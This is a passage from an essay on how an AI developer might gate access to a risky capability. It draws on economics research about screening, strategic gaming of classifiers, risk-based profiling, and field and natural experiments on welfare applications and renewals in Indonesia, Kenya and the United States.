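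The problem is worse when malicious users value access most. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) notes that models of this kind typically assume everyone faces the same costs of gaming. Suppose an applicant's credentials earn a trust score, and each extra point costs anyone $1,000. Malicious users start at 20 points and legitimate users at 50 or more. A malicious user who values access at $50,000 would pay to reach 70, so the developer has to require more than 70 to exclude them. But no legitimate user values access at more than $2,000, so none would pay for more than two extra points. The developer would shut out every legitimate user who starts below about 68.

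Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider how much weight to put on a measure that people can manipulate. In their model, what the decision-maker observes is

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *η* is what the person would have shown with no incentive to game, *γ* is their gaming ability, *β* is the weight the decision puts on the measure *x*, and *m* is how easy the measure is to manipulate. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the decision-maker could subtract the boost from gaming and recover *η*. Because gaming ability varies, a high *x* may come from someone who is well qualified or from someone who is good at gaming. Putting more weight on *x* leads to more gaming, which makes *x* less informative.

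In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, the data justify giving a measure a weight of 1 before anyone games it. A decision-maker who keeps updating the weight as people adapt might settle at 0.7, but would make more accurate decisions at 0.6. People game the measure less at 0.6, so the data look more reliable and seem to justify a weight of 0.75. The decision-maker has to commit to the lower weight anyway, because raising it would bring the gaming back. An AI developer that found that well-written project plans predicted good behaviour would also be tempted to give them more weight than it should.

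In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik show that higher stakes make people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural behaviour. The same screening questions may therefore reveal less about applicants when they control access to a more valuable capability. The National Research Council was similarly concerned that the spies who matter most have the strongest reasons and the most resources to learn to beat the polygraph.

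### Checking people in proportion to risk

A developer with limited staff might investigate people in proportion to their estimated risk. Press showed in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* that this is sometimes no better than choosing people at random. He considered checkpoints, such as those at airports, where officials select people for extra screening but don't remember whom they have already cleared.

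Let *p*<sub>j</sub> be the chance that person *j* is the one culprit, and *q*<sub>j</sub> the chance that any given check falls on that person. If *j* is the culprit, officials need 1/*q*<sub>j</sub> checks on average to reach them. The expected number of checks is therefore the sum of *p*<sub>j</sub>/*q*<sub>j</sub> over everyone. When officials set *q*<sub>j</sub> equal to *p*<sub>j</sub>, each term is 1, so the total equals the number of people, which is the same total they would get if everyone were equally likely to be checked.

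If officials don't track whom they have already checked, the best rule is to check people in proportion to the square root of their risk. Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* gives the example of a person who is nine times as likely as another to be a threat, and whom officials should therefore check three times as often. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 travellers are each nine times as likely as any of the others to be the culprit. Finding the culprit takes 10,000 checks on average if officials select people at random or in direct proportion to risk, but 8,000 under the square-root rule. Selecting in direct proportion to risk wastes effort because officials repeatedly check the same innocent high-risk people.

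Officials with perfect records would need far fewer checks, about 3,000 on average, because they could check each traveller once, from highest to lowest risk. An AI developer keeps records, so Press's result doesn't mean it should ignore risk when it reviews applications. The result matters more for repeated audits of users already admitted. Press also found that the square-root rule comes closer to optimal when a check can miss the culprit, because even officials with good records must then check people more than once. Hoogstrate (2013) points out that Press assumed the population contains exactly one culprit.

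Risk estimates can save a lot of effort when the target is less rare. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* examines police searches for weapons. Officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. They could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks by frisking only people with a high probability of carrying one.

If a fixed profile always passes the same kind of applicant, an organised group can also make repeated attempts to learn what passes, then use it again. Keeping the profile secret helps only for a while because, as Hardt and colleagues observe, outsiders can often learn about a rule from its decisions. Even if every attempt had an independent 95% chance of detection, a group that made 14 attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one person through. Random checks on people who pass make a successful profile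 less dependable, but they don't stop the group from trying again. The developer also has to make each attempt difficult, for example by requiring a different verified identity every time.

### Who is dangerous and who becomes more dangerous with access

A risk score usually estimates whether a person is malicious, but the developer's decision depends on how much more harm the person would do with access. An attacker skilled enough to do the damage without a model may gain little from one, while a less skilled attacker might gain a great deal.

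Suppose applicant A has a 1% chance of being malicious, but access would add only $100,000 to the harm A could do. Applicant B has a 0.1% chance, but access would add $10 million. The expected added harm is $1,000 for A and $10,000 for B. A developer that ranked them by their chance of being malicious would refuse A first, although B is the greater risk. The *H* in the threshold formula should therefore be the harm that access adds, which can differ between applicants.

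Liu and colleagues make the same distinction for public services, where an agency can choose whom to help by how badly they would fare without help or by how much help would change their outcome. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) compares the two approaches in an experiment with over 53,000 college students on reminders to renew financial aid applications. In the 2017 part of the experiment, 37% of students renewed on time without the extra reminders, and the reminders raised this by 6.4 percentage points.

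Athey and colleagues used the results to estimate what would have happened if the college had sent reminders to only half the students. Choosing the students least likely to renew would have achieved less than a third of the full benefit, which was worse than choosing at random. Many of these students were unlikely to renew even with a reminder. Using a statistical model to choose the students with the largest predicted response would have achieved about 68% of the benefit. The best method combined predictions of who would renew anyway with a simple model of the effect of reminders, and would have achieved about 75%.

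An AI developer can't run the equivalent experiment, because it would have to admit suspected attackers at random and wait to see what they did. It could instead measure how much the model helps people of different skill levels with harmless tasks, estimate each applicant's intent separately, and combine the two. However, success at a harmless task may be a poor guide to what someone could do in a real attack.

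### Few confirmed cases to learn from

A risk score also needs examples of malicious users, and a developer may have very few. The National Research Council noted that the true base rate is never known in any kind of screening. It counted one major spy caught at the FBI among perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. Researchers mostly tested the polygraph on mock crimes, and the Council thought their results almost certainly overstated its accuracy in real investigations.

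Even if a screen caught 19 of 20 confirmed cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. At 75%, five malicious users in the running example would get in instead of one. A developer can measure specificity much more precisely, because it has thousands of legitimate applicants to test the screen on. So a developer could realistically know the 1% error rate in the example, but the 95% sensitivity is closer to a guess.

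The confirmed cases are also probably unrepresentative. Careless attackers are easier to catch, so a model trained on these cases will be best at finding careless attackers. Those who escape notice stay in the data labelled as legitimate users, which trains the model to classify their behaviour as safe. When a developer refuses someone, it never finds out what they would have done with access.

Even with many past cases to learn from, a model can predict poorly. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening condition that is common in hospitals. When outside researchers evaluated the model, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

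A provider without examples of malicious use can instead flag anything unusual. Axelsson calls this anomaly detection and notes that it can catch new kinds of attack. But an attacker can gradually train the system to treat malicious activity as normal. Unusual behaviour is also common among legitimate users, especially independent researchers and people starting work in a new field, so the provider could deny many of them access without evidence that they intend harm.

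## Field experiments on applying, hassle and gaming

Economists have tested several of these ideas by randomly assigning people to different ways of getting a benefit. People who finish a difficult application usually differ from people who don't, often in ways that researchers can't observe. When researchers assign the difficulty at random, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the difficulty.

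### Having to apply for cash in Indonesia

The experiment most like an access gate took place in Indonesia in 2011, as the government extended a cash-transfer programme called PKH to new areas. PKH paid poor families with children an average of $130 a year for up to six years. It targeted roughly the poorest 5% of households in the study area and used a proxy means test of about 30 questions to determine who qualified. Alatas and colleagues worked with the government to compare two ways of deciding who took the test, across 400 villages in Sumatra and Java.

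In 200 randomly chosen villages, officials followed their usual procedure, automatic screening. They started with a list of households from a 2008 survey, then added households that village leaders said it had missed and any others that looked poor. They tested these households at home and enrolled those that passed.

In the other 200 villages, households had to travel to a registration site, queue and take the test there. Before registration opened, facilitators held meetings to explain that the programme was for the very poor. They gave examples of the questions but did not reveal the formula. Officials later repeated the test at the homes of most households that passed.

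Applying took up to half a day and would have cost the average household about $1.70 in travel and lost time. A survey firm had measured the consumption of 3,998 households before anyone in the villages heard about the programme, so the researchers knew how poor each household was regardless of what it later told officials.

| | Automatic screening | Having to apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Households tested | 35% | 38% |
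| Households enrolled | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Poorest 5% enrolled | 7% | 16% |
| Better-off half enrolled | 2.5% | 1% |
| Average cost to each household tested | $0.10 | $1.37 |

Poor households were much more likely to apply. The share that applied was 61% at the 5th percentile of consumption, 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile. Recipients who had to apply consumed 21% less than those screened automatically. That estimate comes from only 159 recipients and falls to 11% when the researchers compare villages within the same small area. With another 745 recipients from a later survey, the gap was 18% to 19% by either method, so the result looks solid.

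The application requirement seems to have reduced both inclusion and exclusion errors, although it would normally be expected to increase exclusion errors. Automatic screening reached only about a third of households, and officials probably overlooked some of the poorest, who could come forward themselves when applications were open. Even so, 84% of the poorest 5% received nothing, because many didn't apply and the test rejected many who did.

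An AI developer, by contrast, can run an automatic check on every customer at little cost. Alatas and colleagues simulated the equivalent for Indonesia by applying the same test to every surveyed household in the automatic-screening villages. Recipients who had to apply were still about 12% poorer than recipients under this universal test. But the usual trade-off returned, because requiring an application led to far fewer inclusion errors and probably more exclusion errors. A developer that already screens everyone would probably lose some legitimate users by adding an application step.

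The application helped because households knew things about themselves that the test missed. Among households whose assets predicted the same consumption, those that actually consumed more were less likely to apply. The test would have wrongly passed some of these better-off households.

The benefits of self-targeting outweighed the burden on applicants. The poverty gap measures how far households fall below the poverty line. For the same government budget, and after subtracting what applicants spent on applying, self-targeting achieved 39% of the reduction in this gap that perfect targeting would have, compared with 27% to 30% for automatic screening.

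Whether applications also save the government money depends on which version of automatic screening they are compared with. *Targeting the poor*, by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, reports that administrative costs in the experiment were about $0.68 per household in the village for self-targeting and $3.11 for automatic screening. But the government's national version of automatic screening cost about $0.48 per household, because it spread its expenses over many more households.

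### Why the first step sorted households

The classic explanation is that time is worth more to richer people, so they lose more by queuing. Alatas and colleagues found that this played only a small part. Their model, fitted to data from the villages that used applications, assumes that households weigh their chance of passing against the burden of applying.

The very poorest households had up to about a 40% chance of passing, while a household in the middle had a 3.6% chance. Most better-off households expected to fail, so they didn't apply.

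The researchers then used the model to simulate what would happen if every household expected the same chance of passing. In the villages with more distant registration sites, the model had predicted that households below the poverty line would be 2.08 times as likely to apply as those above it. With equal expectations, that ratio fell to 1.01. Nearly all the sorting therefore came from differences in how likely households thought they were to pass.

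This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers didn't randomly vary what households believed. The model also predicts that 72% of households below the poverty line would apply at the more distant sites, but only 53% did.

The cost of applying also seems too small to explain the result by itself. A 3.6% chance of receiving $780 over six years is worth about $28 before discounting for delay, many times the $1.70 cost. Households may have cared much less about money that was years away. The model also includes a personal reluctance to apply, equivalent to about $8 on average, which could include the psychological burden of applying. Embarrassment was probably not a major part of it, since only one of 237 non-applicants in a later survey said they worried about others seeing them as poor.

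### Why a longer journey did not help

The researchers also randomly varied the distance to the registration site. It averaged 0.27 kilometres in half of the villages that used applications and 1.83 kilometres in the other half. The longer journey reduced the share of households that applied from 59% to 53% among those below the poverty line, and from 39% to 34% among those above it. Both groups shrank by similar proportions, so the mix of applicants barely changed. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect on the mix, but it was probably smaller than the effect of having to apply at all.

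Based on the model, this is probably because most households that expected to fail had stayed at home even when the site was close, and the rest applied partly for personal reasons unrelated to income. Without those personal differences, the ratio of poor to non-poor application rates at the distant sites would have risen from 2.08 to 2.63. Richer households' easier access to transport made almost no difference, though in theory it might have mattered.

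Alatas and colleagues also simulated making the wait at the distant sites six times as long. This raised the average applicant's cost from about $1.38 to $3.75 and reduced applications from 37.9% to 35.4% of households. The poverty gap hardly changed, so targeting did not visibly improve.

### What a screen adds to a small cost

For an access gate, the Indonesian result suggests that a small burden on applicants works best when it is followed by a screen that the wrong people expect to fail. Suppose that, in the running example, applying costs $200 and the developer then uses the screen with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. A legitimate user has a 99% chance of approval, so applying is worthwhile if they value access at more than about $202. A malicious user has a 5% chance, so they would have to value access at more than $4,000, about 20 times as much.

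That would discourage many casual troublemakers, but not the malicious users in the running example, who value access at $50,000 and so have an expected gain of $2,500 from each application. To keep them away, the developer would have to require more than $2,500 worth of money or effort, which is more than any legitimate user would accept. A better option is to make each rejection also cost an attacker more than about $2,400, for example by exposing a forged identity that was expensive to create. Applying would then no longer be worthwhile.

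What applicants know about the screen also affects who applies. According to the model, about half of the Indonesian households understood which characteristics the test measured, while the others knew only that richer households were less likely to pass. If every household had understood the test, recipients would have been richer, with average consumption about 5% higher, because better-off families with few visible assets would have realised that they could pass. A developer might therefore say who a tier is for and that such people usually get in, without publishing how it scores applications. Saying nothing would be worse, since legitimate users who underestimate their chances may not apply.

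### Vouchers for water treatment in Kenya and Malawi

Applicants in Indonesia had to pass a test, but *Targeting health subsidies through a nonprice mechanism* (Dupas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) examines a small hassle with no test. Chlorine solution makes drinking water safer, but many families who accept it for free never use it, often because they dislike the taste.

The researchers recruited 1,118 parents of children aged 6 to 12 months in the waiting rooms of four clinics in western Kenya and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group received a large free bottle of chlorine immediately and another at home a few months later. The second received 12 monthly vouchers, each good for a small free bottle at a local shop or the clinic. The third could buy the small bottles at half price, about $0.15 each. Three to five months later, the researchers visited the families' homes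 to see who was using the chlorine.

*Improving the Targeting of Preventive Health Subsidies through Vouchers in Western Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that 34% of households in the free-delivery group had chlorine in their water, one percentage point more than in the voucher group. Parents redeemed only 40% of the vouchers, and Dupas and colleagues found that the voucher programme needed 60 percentage points less chlorine than free delivery. Having to redeem the voucher at a shop deterred almost no parents except those who wouldn't have used the chlorine.

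The trip worked as an ordeal because a family that didn't plan to use chlorine gained almost nothing from having it, so even a short walk was more trouble than the bottle was worth. Because the vouchers were monthly, families who had lost interest could also stop collecting the chlorine.

An AI developer could use a similar rule by asking users to renew access every few months. Renewal would remove unused accounts, which someone could otherwise steal or buy. But it wouldn't identify malicious users. They intend to use their access, so all 20 in the running example would renew.

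Only 52% of parents in the half-price group bought any chlorine, and only 12% of households in the group had it in their water at the follow-up visit. Wealthier families were more likely to buy it, while poorer families were more likely to redeem vouchers. The theoretical case for a fee over paperwork assumed that both deter the same people, but in Kenya the fee and the vouchers deterred different people. For AI access, a fee might mostly exclude students and researchers without an institution to pay for them, even if they would be willing to spend an hour on a form.

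A later trial in Malawi compared the same kind of self-selection with distribution by health workers. For 18 months, some households with young children received monthly coupons for free chlorine, while community health workers brought it to others during routine visits. Dupas, Nhlema and colleagues (2021) found in *Expanding Access to Clean Water for the Rural Poor* that only about 40% of households used free chlorine and that coupons were better at directing it to those households. J-PAL adds that the coupon programme also reduced child illness more than the health workers' visits did. Households' own choices again showed whether they wanted to use the product, which a health worker's visit didn't.

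### Information and help with US food-aid applications

Other experiments make applying easier instead of harder. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, studied the US food-aid programme SNAP, which only 42% of eligible elderly people used in 2012. Applicants had to provide documents and complete an interview. In surveys from the 1990s, applying took about five hours on average, although the government has since simplified the process. Benefits for the eligible elderly averaged about $1,500 a year.

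The researchers worked with a charity, Benefits Data Trust, and the state of Pennsylvania. They identified about 30,000 people aged 60 or over who received Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, but not SNAP, although they were probably eligible for it. A third of them, chosen at random, received nothing. Another third received a letter saying that they probably qualified, with a government phone number, and a follow-up postcard. The last third received almost the same letter and postcard, but with the charity's number. The charity's staff asked callers about their circumstances, filled in the application, advised on documents and dealt with questions from the state.

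Over the next nine months, 6% of the first group enrolled in SNAP, compared with 11% of those who received only information and 18% of those who were also offered help. About 30% of people in each of the two groups that received letters called, so the difference in enrollment between those groups probably came from the help itself and not from people expecting it. Leaving out the postcard reduced the effect of information by about a fifth, which suggests that some people had forgotten or overlooked the first letter.

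Each additional enrolment cost little, about $20 with letters alone and about $60 with letters and help. In groups of 10,000 people, letters alone brought in about 500 more enrolments, and letters with help brought in about 1,200. The 700 additional people who enrolled because of the help cost roughly $90 each. A developer might find that worthwhile for an access programme, but it would first need a way to find likely legitimate users, whereas Pennsylvania could use its Medicaid records to find people to contact.

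The people who enrolled because of the letters or the help were less needy than those who enrolled without either. They qualified for smaller benefits, had fewer illnesses, and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their first language. This fits the older theory that hassle mostly discourages people with less need, since reducing it brought them in. But the 70% who didn't call were needier than those who did, and most of them did not enrol.

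A similar programme for AI access might mostly attract engineers at reasonably organised companies and still get no reply from the hospital's overworked security engineer. Reaching that engineer could take a phone call or a visit from someone they already trust.

Getting more people to apply doesn't always benefit them much. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo point out that if people judge the value of a benefit correctly, those who apply only after a small reduction in hassle were almost indifferent about applying before. Most of the gain goes to people who would have applied anyway. In the running example, reducing the $200 ordeal to $100 would bring in about 5,000 more legitimate users, who would gain about $250,000 in total, while the 89,982 who already applied would save about $9 million.

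The calculation changes if people underestimate what they would gain. An engineer who would gain $1,000 from access but expects to gain only $150 won't complete an application that costs $200. Correcting that mistake would leave the engineer $800 better off. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found evidence that people underestimated the value of applying for SNAP, and that needier people underestimated it more. In their calculations, the programme would have done substantially more good if it had reached needier people.

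Helping people apply wouldn't bring in more malicious users in the running example, even though it makes applying easier for them too. The $200 ordeal deters none of them, and help with a form doesn't reduce the fear of punishment that keeps 15 of them away from the identity check. In Pennsylvania, about 75% of applications succeeded in each of the three groups, which suggests that easier applications didn't attract an unusual number of ineligible people. The main danger is that staff might coach an attacker on what to write, so staff shouldn't reveal how the developer scores answers.

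### Gaming an algorithm in Kenya and a census in Indonesia

The experiments so far concern who applies. Others have tested whether people change their behaviour or their answers to get past a prediction.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a large field experiment in Kenya on how people game an algorithm. Lenders there use records of phone activity to decide who gets a small loan. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, and the researchers paid them to change particular habits to see how hard each one was to fake. For instance, people can easily send more messages but have less control over how many they receive.

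The researchers used these estimates to build a decision rule that relied less on habits that were easy to fake. They then paid participants if a rule placed them in a particular category, such as people with high incomes, and told some of them how the rule worked. When participants had this information, the adjusted rule made better decisions than a standard one. The result supports the theoretical case for giving less weight to evidence that applicants can manipulate, and the method offers a way to identify that evidence.

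An AI developer could run a version of this test by paying security professionals to pass its gate under a false identity. It could record the time and money they spent on each requirement, then rely more on the requirements that took the most to fake. Professionals on a short contract would probably find fewer weaknesses than a government or criminal group with months to prepare, so the results would be a rough guide at best.

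People don't always game a test as much as theory predicts. In a 2018 working paper, *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues studied an Indonesian census of 25 million households that the government used to decide who should get aid. In randomly selected provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards, which gave households there a reason to hide these items or avoid buying them.

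Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, but the difference didn't last. Television sales and actual SIM card ownership didn't fall. Some families seem to have changed their answers, but there was no sign that they changed what they owned.

Lying about owning a television is easier than going without one, just as changing a stated purpose is easier than changing a career. The Indonesian households also had little to gain from lying in any one answer, since they didn't know how much it would count. An attacker would have a much stronger reason to find out how much each answer counts.

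### Letting only some people choose

A programme can use different methods for different people. In *Choosing Who Chooses*, a 2022 working paper, Ida, Ishihara and colleagues tested a combination of prediction and self-selection in a Japanese programme that paid households to save electricity. They randomly assigned households to take part automatically, be left out, or choose whether to join.

The researchers compared the groups to estimate which arrangement worked best for each type of household. They found that a policy combining all three arrangements would do more good than one that used the same data only to decide which households to include. Among some types of household, those that chose to join were the ones whose participation did the most good, but among other types, free choice made the results worse.

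An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose including a household costs $10, and half of all households would save electricity worth $30 while the other half would save nothing. In one neighbourhood of 100 households, only the savers choose to sign up. The net gain is $1,000, compared with $500 if everyone takes part. In a second such neighbourhood, the savers are too busy to sign up and only the others join. The result is a loss of $500, whereas including everyone would still produce a gain of $500.

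A developer could likewise use existing data to decide which applicants should face a choice. It might admit people with long, confirmed records, refuse those with strong signs of danger, and offer the rest a more demanding check that they could decline. The check would be useful only if the people who accepted it were safer on average than those who declined, which is more plausible for an identity check than for extra paperwork.

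The developer would also have trouble estimating the boundaries between the groups. Ida and colleagues could observe every household's electricity use, including that of households enrolled automatically, but a developer has no comparable record of the harm that users do.

### No applicant was trying to do harm

None of these experiments included people who wanted the benefit in order to hurt someone. The unwanted applicants in Indonesia were better-off families hoping for $130 a year. In Kenya, the researchers invited people to fool the phone algorithm, and families did nothing worse with the chlorine than leave it unused.

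The findings about legitimate users are therefore the most useful to a developer. The experiments are a much weaker guide to how many attackers a gate would stop. The better-off Indonesian families stayed home because the likely reward wasn't worth a morning in a queue, but an attacker might accept 19 rejections for one success.

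## Observational studies of who is wrongly excluded

Governments sometimes make a programme harder to use in some places before others, for example by closing an office, hiring a contractor or adding a form. Economists call this a natural experiment if it lets them compare people who faced the change with similar people who didn't. Such studies can cover millions of people over many years, which field experiments rarely do. Their weakness is that the places where the change happened weren't chosen at random.

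Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose two towns each send in 40 applications a quarter. The office in one town closes, and that town's applications fall to 38 while the other's rise to 42. If applications in both towns would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the closure reduced the first town's applications by 4, or about 10%. Researchers can check whether applications in the two towns followed similar trends before the closure, but they can't observe what would have happened without it. If a large employer opened in the first town that same month, the new jobs might explain some of the drop.

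People who never apply also leave no record of what they needed. Researchers have to infer who gave up from which kinds of applicants become scarcer, and they judge need from whatever the files contain, such as past earnings or an official's decision. Finkelstein (2024) similarly notes in *Redistribution*, a set of lecture slides, that a government would ideally target people by how much an extra dollar is worth to them. She and her co-author had no measure of that in their food-aid experiment.

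### Closing Social Security offices

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, used the closure of local US Social Security offices to study who gave up on applying for disability benefits. The Social Security Administration closed 118 of these offices from 2000 onwards and kept about 1,230. Their staff help people apply, including with detailed forms about medication, treatment and work history, but separate state offices make the medical decisions. A closure therefore made applying harder without changing the medical test.

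The agency was more likely to close offices that had few applications and other offices nearby, so Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. Among offices that eventually closed, nothing they measured consistently predicted when an office would close. Applications in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the closures, and local population and unemployment did not change abruptly when offices closed.

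Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits by 16%, and both effects lasted at least two years. In a typical postcode area, this meant 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards each quarter. The agency would therefore have approved roughly four in five of the applications that the extra hassle deterred, compared with about 55% of applications in the comparison areas.

The losses were concentrated among people whose conditions were serious but not extreme.

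| Severity | Outcome of the application | Change in applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Never approved | −5% |
| Medium | Refused at first, approved on appeal | −34% |
| High | Approved at first, recovery possible or expected | −17% |
| Very high | Approved at first, recovery not expected | −3% |

The medium group consists of people who qualified but had trouble proving it, so they probably had the most to gain from someone who could help with the forms. The size of their loss is less certain than it looks, because Deshpande and Li assume that closures did not change how applicants were classified. If closures also made people less likely to appeal, some applicants who would otherwise have counted as medium would have been classified as low.

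Applications also fell more among people who hadn't finished high school (14%) than among college graduates (5%). Some people applied another way. Online applications rose by 14%, mostly because of high school graduates, and the number of applicants with a representative rose by 26%, though from a low base.

Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall in applications to the longer drive to the nearest open office, which grew by about 10 minutes. They attribute 54% to crowding at the remaining offices and 42% to other difficulties of switching offices. Yet they found that waits grew by only about 5 minutes and processing times by about 3 days. For such small delays to explain the whole response, people on the margin of applying would have to value their time at $100 an hour, although applicants had typically earned about $15,000 a year before applying. Finkelstein suggests that people may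 have taken the closure as a sign that the whole process would be difficult, or may not have been rationally weighing the effort against the benefits at all.

Whether the closures did harm overall depends on who should receive benefits. Under the government's current standard, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only people with the most severe conditions should receive benefits, the closures would be a net gain, since nearly all of those people still applied.

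### Losing people at renewal in Indiana

In late 2006 Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process welfare applications and renewals. Until then a local caseworker had guided each family through the forms in person. Starting in October 2007, IBM moved 59 of the state's 92 counties to websites and call centres. Applicants who called reached a different operator each time.

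The call centres couldn't cope. About 11,000 documents were waiting in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had gone missing. A single missing document could lead to a refusal, and the refusal notice didn't specify what was wrong. An account in a later court case described a woman who lost her benefits because she missed a renewal interview while in hospital with terminal cancer. Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009 and ended the contract that December.

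Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared the automated counties with the rest, using records on nearly 3 million recipients. A year after the switch, enrolment was 15% lower in SNAP, the food-aid programme, 24% lower in TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children, and 4% lower in Medicaid. The automated counties were poorer and more rural, and the 2008 recession began during the rollout. But food-aid enrolment in the two groups had moved together for the previous 18 years, through earlier recessions and expansions, which makes the comparison more believable. The Medicaid result is the weakest of the three because it is not statistically significant when Wu and Meyer account for counties in the same region having similar outcomes.

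The records followed people over time, so Wu and Meyer could separate those who never got onto SNAP from those who dropped out. The figures below compare how people joined and left SNAP in the automated counties with how they did so elsewhere.

| | People joining | People leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average income, 2005–2007 | 8.9% lower | 7.9% lower |
| Share with a disabled household member | 6.7% higher | 5.1% higher |
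| Length of time on the programme | 12.4% longer | 9.3% longer |

Those who still joined were needier than before, so the people discouraged from joining were mostly the less needy. Those who left were also needier than before, which means the system was removing people who should have stayed.

Wu and Meyer explain this with a model in which a burden drives away both the least needy, who decide that the benefit isn't worth the trouble, and the most needy, who can't manage the forms. Many first-time applicants belong to the less needy group. By the time of renewal, most of that group has left, and the people who fail are mainly those who can't manage the forms.

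Looking only at the average recipient would have hidden the damage. People who remained on SNAP in the automated counties had incomes 2.8% lower than recipients elsewhere and were needier on 12 of 13 measures. By that standard, the automated system had improved targeting, even though it lost hundreds of thousands of documents. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it judged a gate by how well qualified the remaining users were, without counting the qualified people who no longer had access.

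The programmes that required renewal most often lost the most people. TANF recipients had to renew every 6 months and report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year. To check that the difference wasn't simply because TANF recipients were worse off, Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving TANF, SNAP and Medicaid together. Over the following three years, their TANF receipt fell by 11.5%, their SNAP receipt by 4.2%, and their Medicaid receipt hardly at all. Since these were the same people, the differences must have come largely from the programmes' procedures.

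Indiana's experience shows that frequent renewal can exclude legitimate users, even though the Kenyan chlorine vouchers made it look like an easy way to remove unused accounts. If 5% of legitimate users in the running example missed a renewal deadline regardless of how much they valued access, about 5,000 people would lose it, and if they never returned, the lost access would be worth about $5 million a year. A developer could avoid most of this loss by closing only idle accounts and automatically renewing active users whose details haven't changed.

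### Automatic enrolment and what voluntary applications reveal

When low-income people in Massachusetts's health insurance exchange stopped paying their premiums, the state moved them to a free plan instead of cancelling their cover. McIntyre, Shepard and Wagner, in *Can Automatic Retention Improve Health Insurance Market Outcomes?*, found that the policy switched 14% of consumers a year and disproportionately kept healthy people who were cheap to insure.

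That complicates the usual case for ordeals. Excluding healthy people saves little money because they cost the insurer very little, which weakens the argument for letting them drop out on the grounds that they need insurance less. Shepard and Wagner studied the reverse kind of change in Massachusetts, where automatic enrolment ended. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) lists that work among several recent studies of hurdles facing beneficiaries, which have tended to find that the hurdles screen out people who would have valued the benefit highly.

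The comparison applies to AI in one respect. Legitimate people who would use a restricted capability only lightly may be the first to give up on a form, but their use adds almost no risk, so driving them away does almost nothing for safety.

Other evidence is more favourable to voluntary enrolment. Finkelstein describes work by Rafkin, Solomon and Soltas (2024), who asked whether people who sign up for US benefits are poorer than their current income suggests. They used a household survey of income, spending and benefits from 1997 to 2019. Among people in the lowest fifth by current income, those who also spent the least received an average of $3,647 a year in benefits, compared with $557 for those in the highest fifth by spending. For example, someone between jobs with large savings has a low current income but may never claim benefits.

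Those averages cover the whole system, so some of the gap may come from rules on savings and family type that exclude people whether or not they apply. The survey also relies on people reporting their own benefits, which they do badly. In Virginia, according to Equitable Growth's *Streamlining applications to social programs unlocks more support for the U.S. families*, surveys miss 30% to 60% of the households that receive both food aid and Medicaid. If better-off recipients were more reluctant to report their benefits, the gap would look larger than it is.

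Even so, the pattern is compatible with the findings on office closures, because Rafkin and colleagues compared people who enrolled with people who didn't, whereas Deshpande and Li measured what happens when an existing process becomes harder. Requiring an application may sort people well while adding further hassle sorts them badly. Likewise, in the Indonesian experiment, having to apply improved targeting but a longer journey did not.

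### When an expert fills in the form

Prior authorisation in American health insurance is an example of a form that does more than waste time. Insurers often refuse to pay for an expensive drug until the patient's doctor has explained why the patient needs it and supplied medical records. Brot and colleagues studied this requirement among low-income members of Medicare's drug insurance programme for the elderly. When these members don't choose a plan, the government assigns them to one at random, and 91% of those in the study stayed with the plan they were given. Since plans restrict different drugs, chance largely determined which patients needed authorisation for a given drug, which makes the study nearly as reliable as an experiment.

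Prior authorisation reduced use of the restricted drugs by 26.9%. About half of the affected patients took a related drug instead, and the other half took none. The restrictions saved $96 a year per member in drug spending and cost about $10 in paperwork. Brot and colleagues based the paperwork figure on earlier estimates of the cost of each form.

Members of this programme pay almost nothing for drugs, so the researchers estimated the value of the drugs patients went without from how similar patients responded when prices dropped to nearly zero. The lost drugs were worth about $56 per member a year if the forms deterred only the patients who valued them least, and about $207 if the forms deterred patients at random. Prior authorisation saved $86 after paperwork costs, so on this simple comparison it does good in the first case and harm in the second. Brot and colleagues couldn't tell which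 case was closer to the truth, and their estimates of the effect on health were too imprecise to settle it.

The benefit of the forms seems to depend on where insurers use them. Insurers mostly restricted expensive drugs with few users, so there was little paperwork for each dollar saved. Extending the forms to every unrestricted drug would have cost more in extra paperwork than it saved. A developer that demanded the same documents for every sensitive question, not only the most dangerous ones, could expect a similar result.

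Brot and colleagues suggest that ordeals work better when they elicit information than when they only impose a burden. They cite Gandhi and Shi's work on physical therapy, where most of the benefit of screening seems to have come from monitoring. For AI access, asking a laboratory's biosafety officer about its equipment and approvals could produce evidence that a general questionnaire would not. However, that evidence would be only as reliable as the person giving it. An insurer already knows that it is dealing with a real doctor, whereas a developer would first have to verify that the person answering is a real biosafety officer.

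### How many poor households a formula misses

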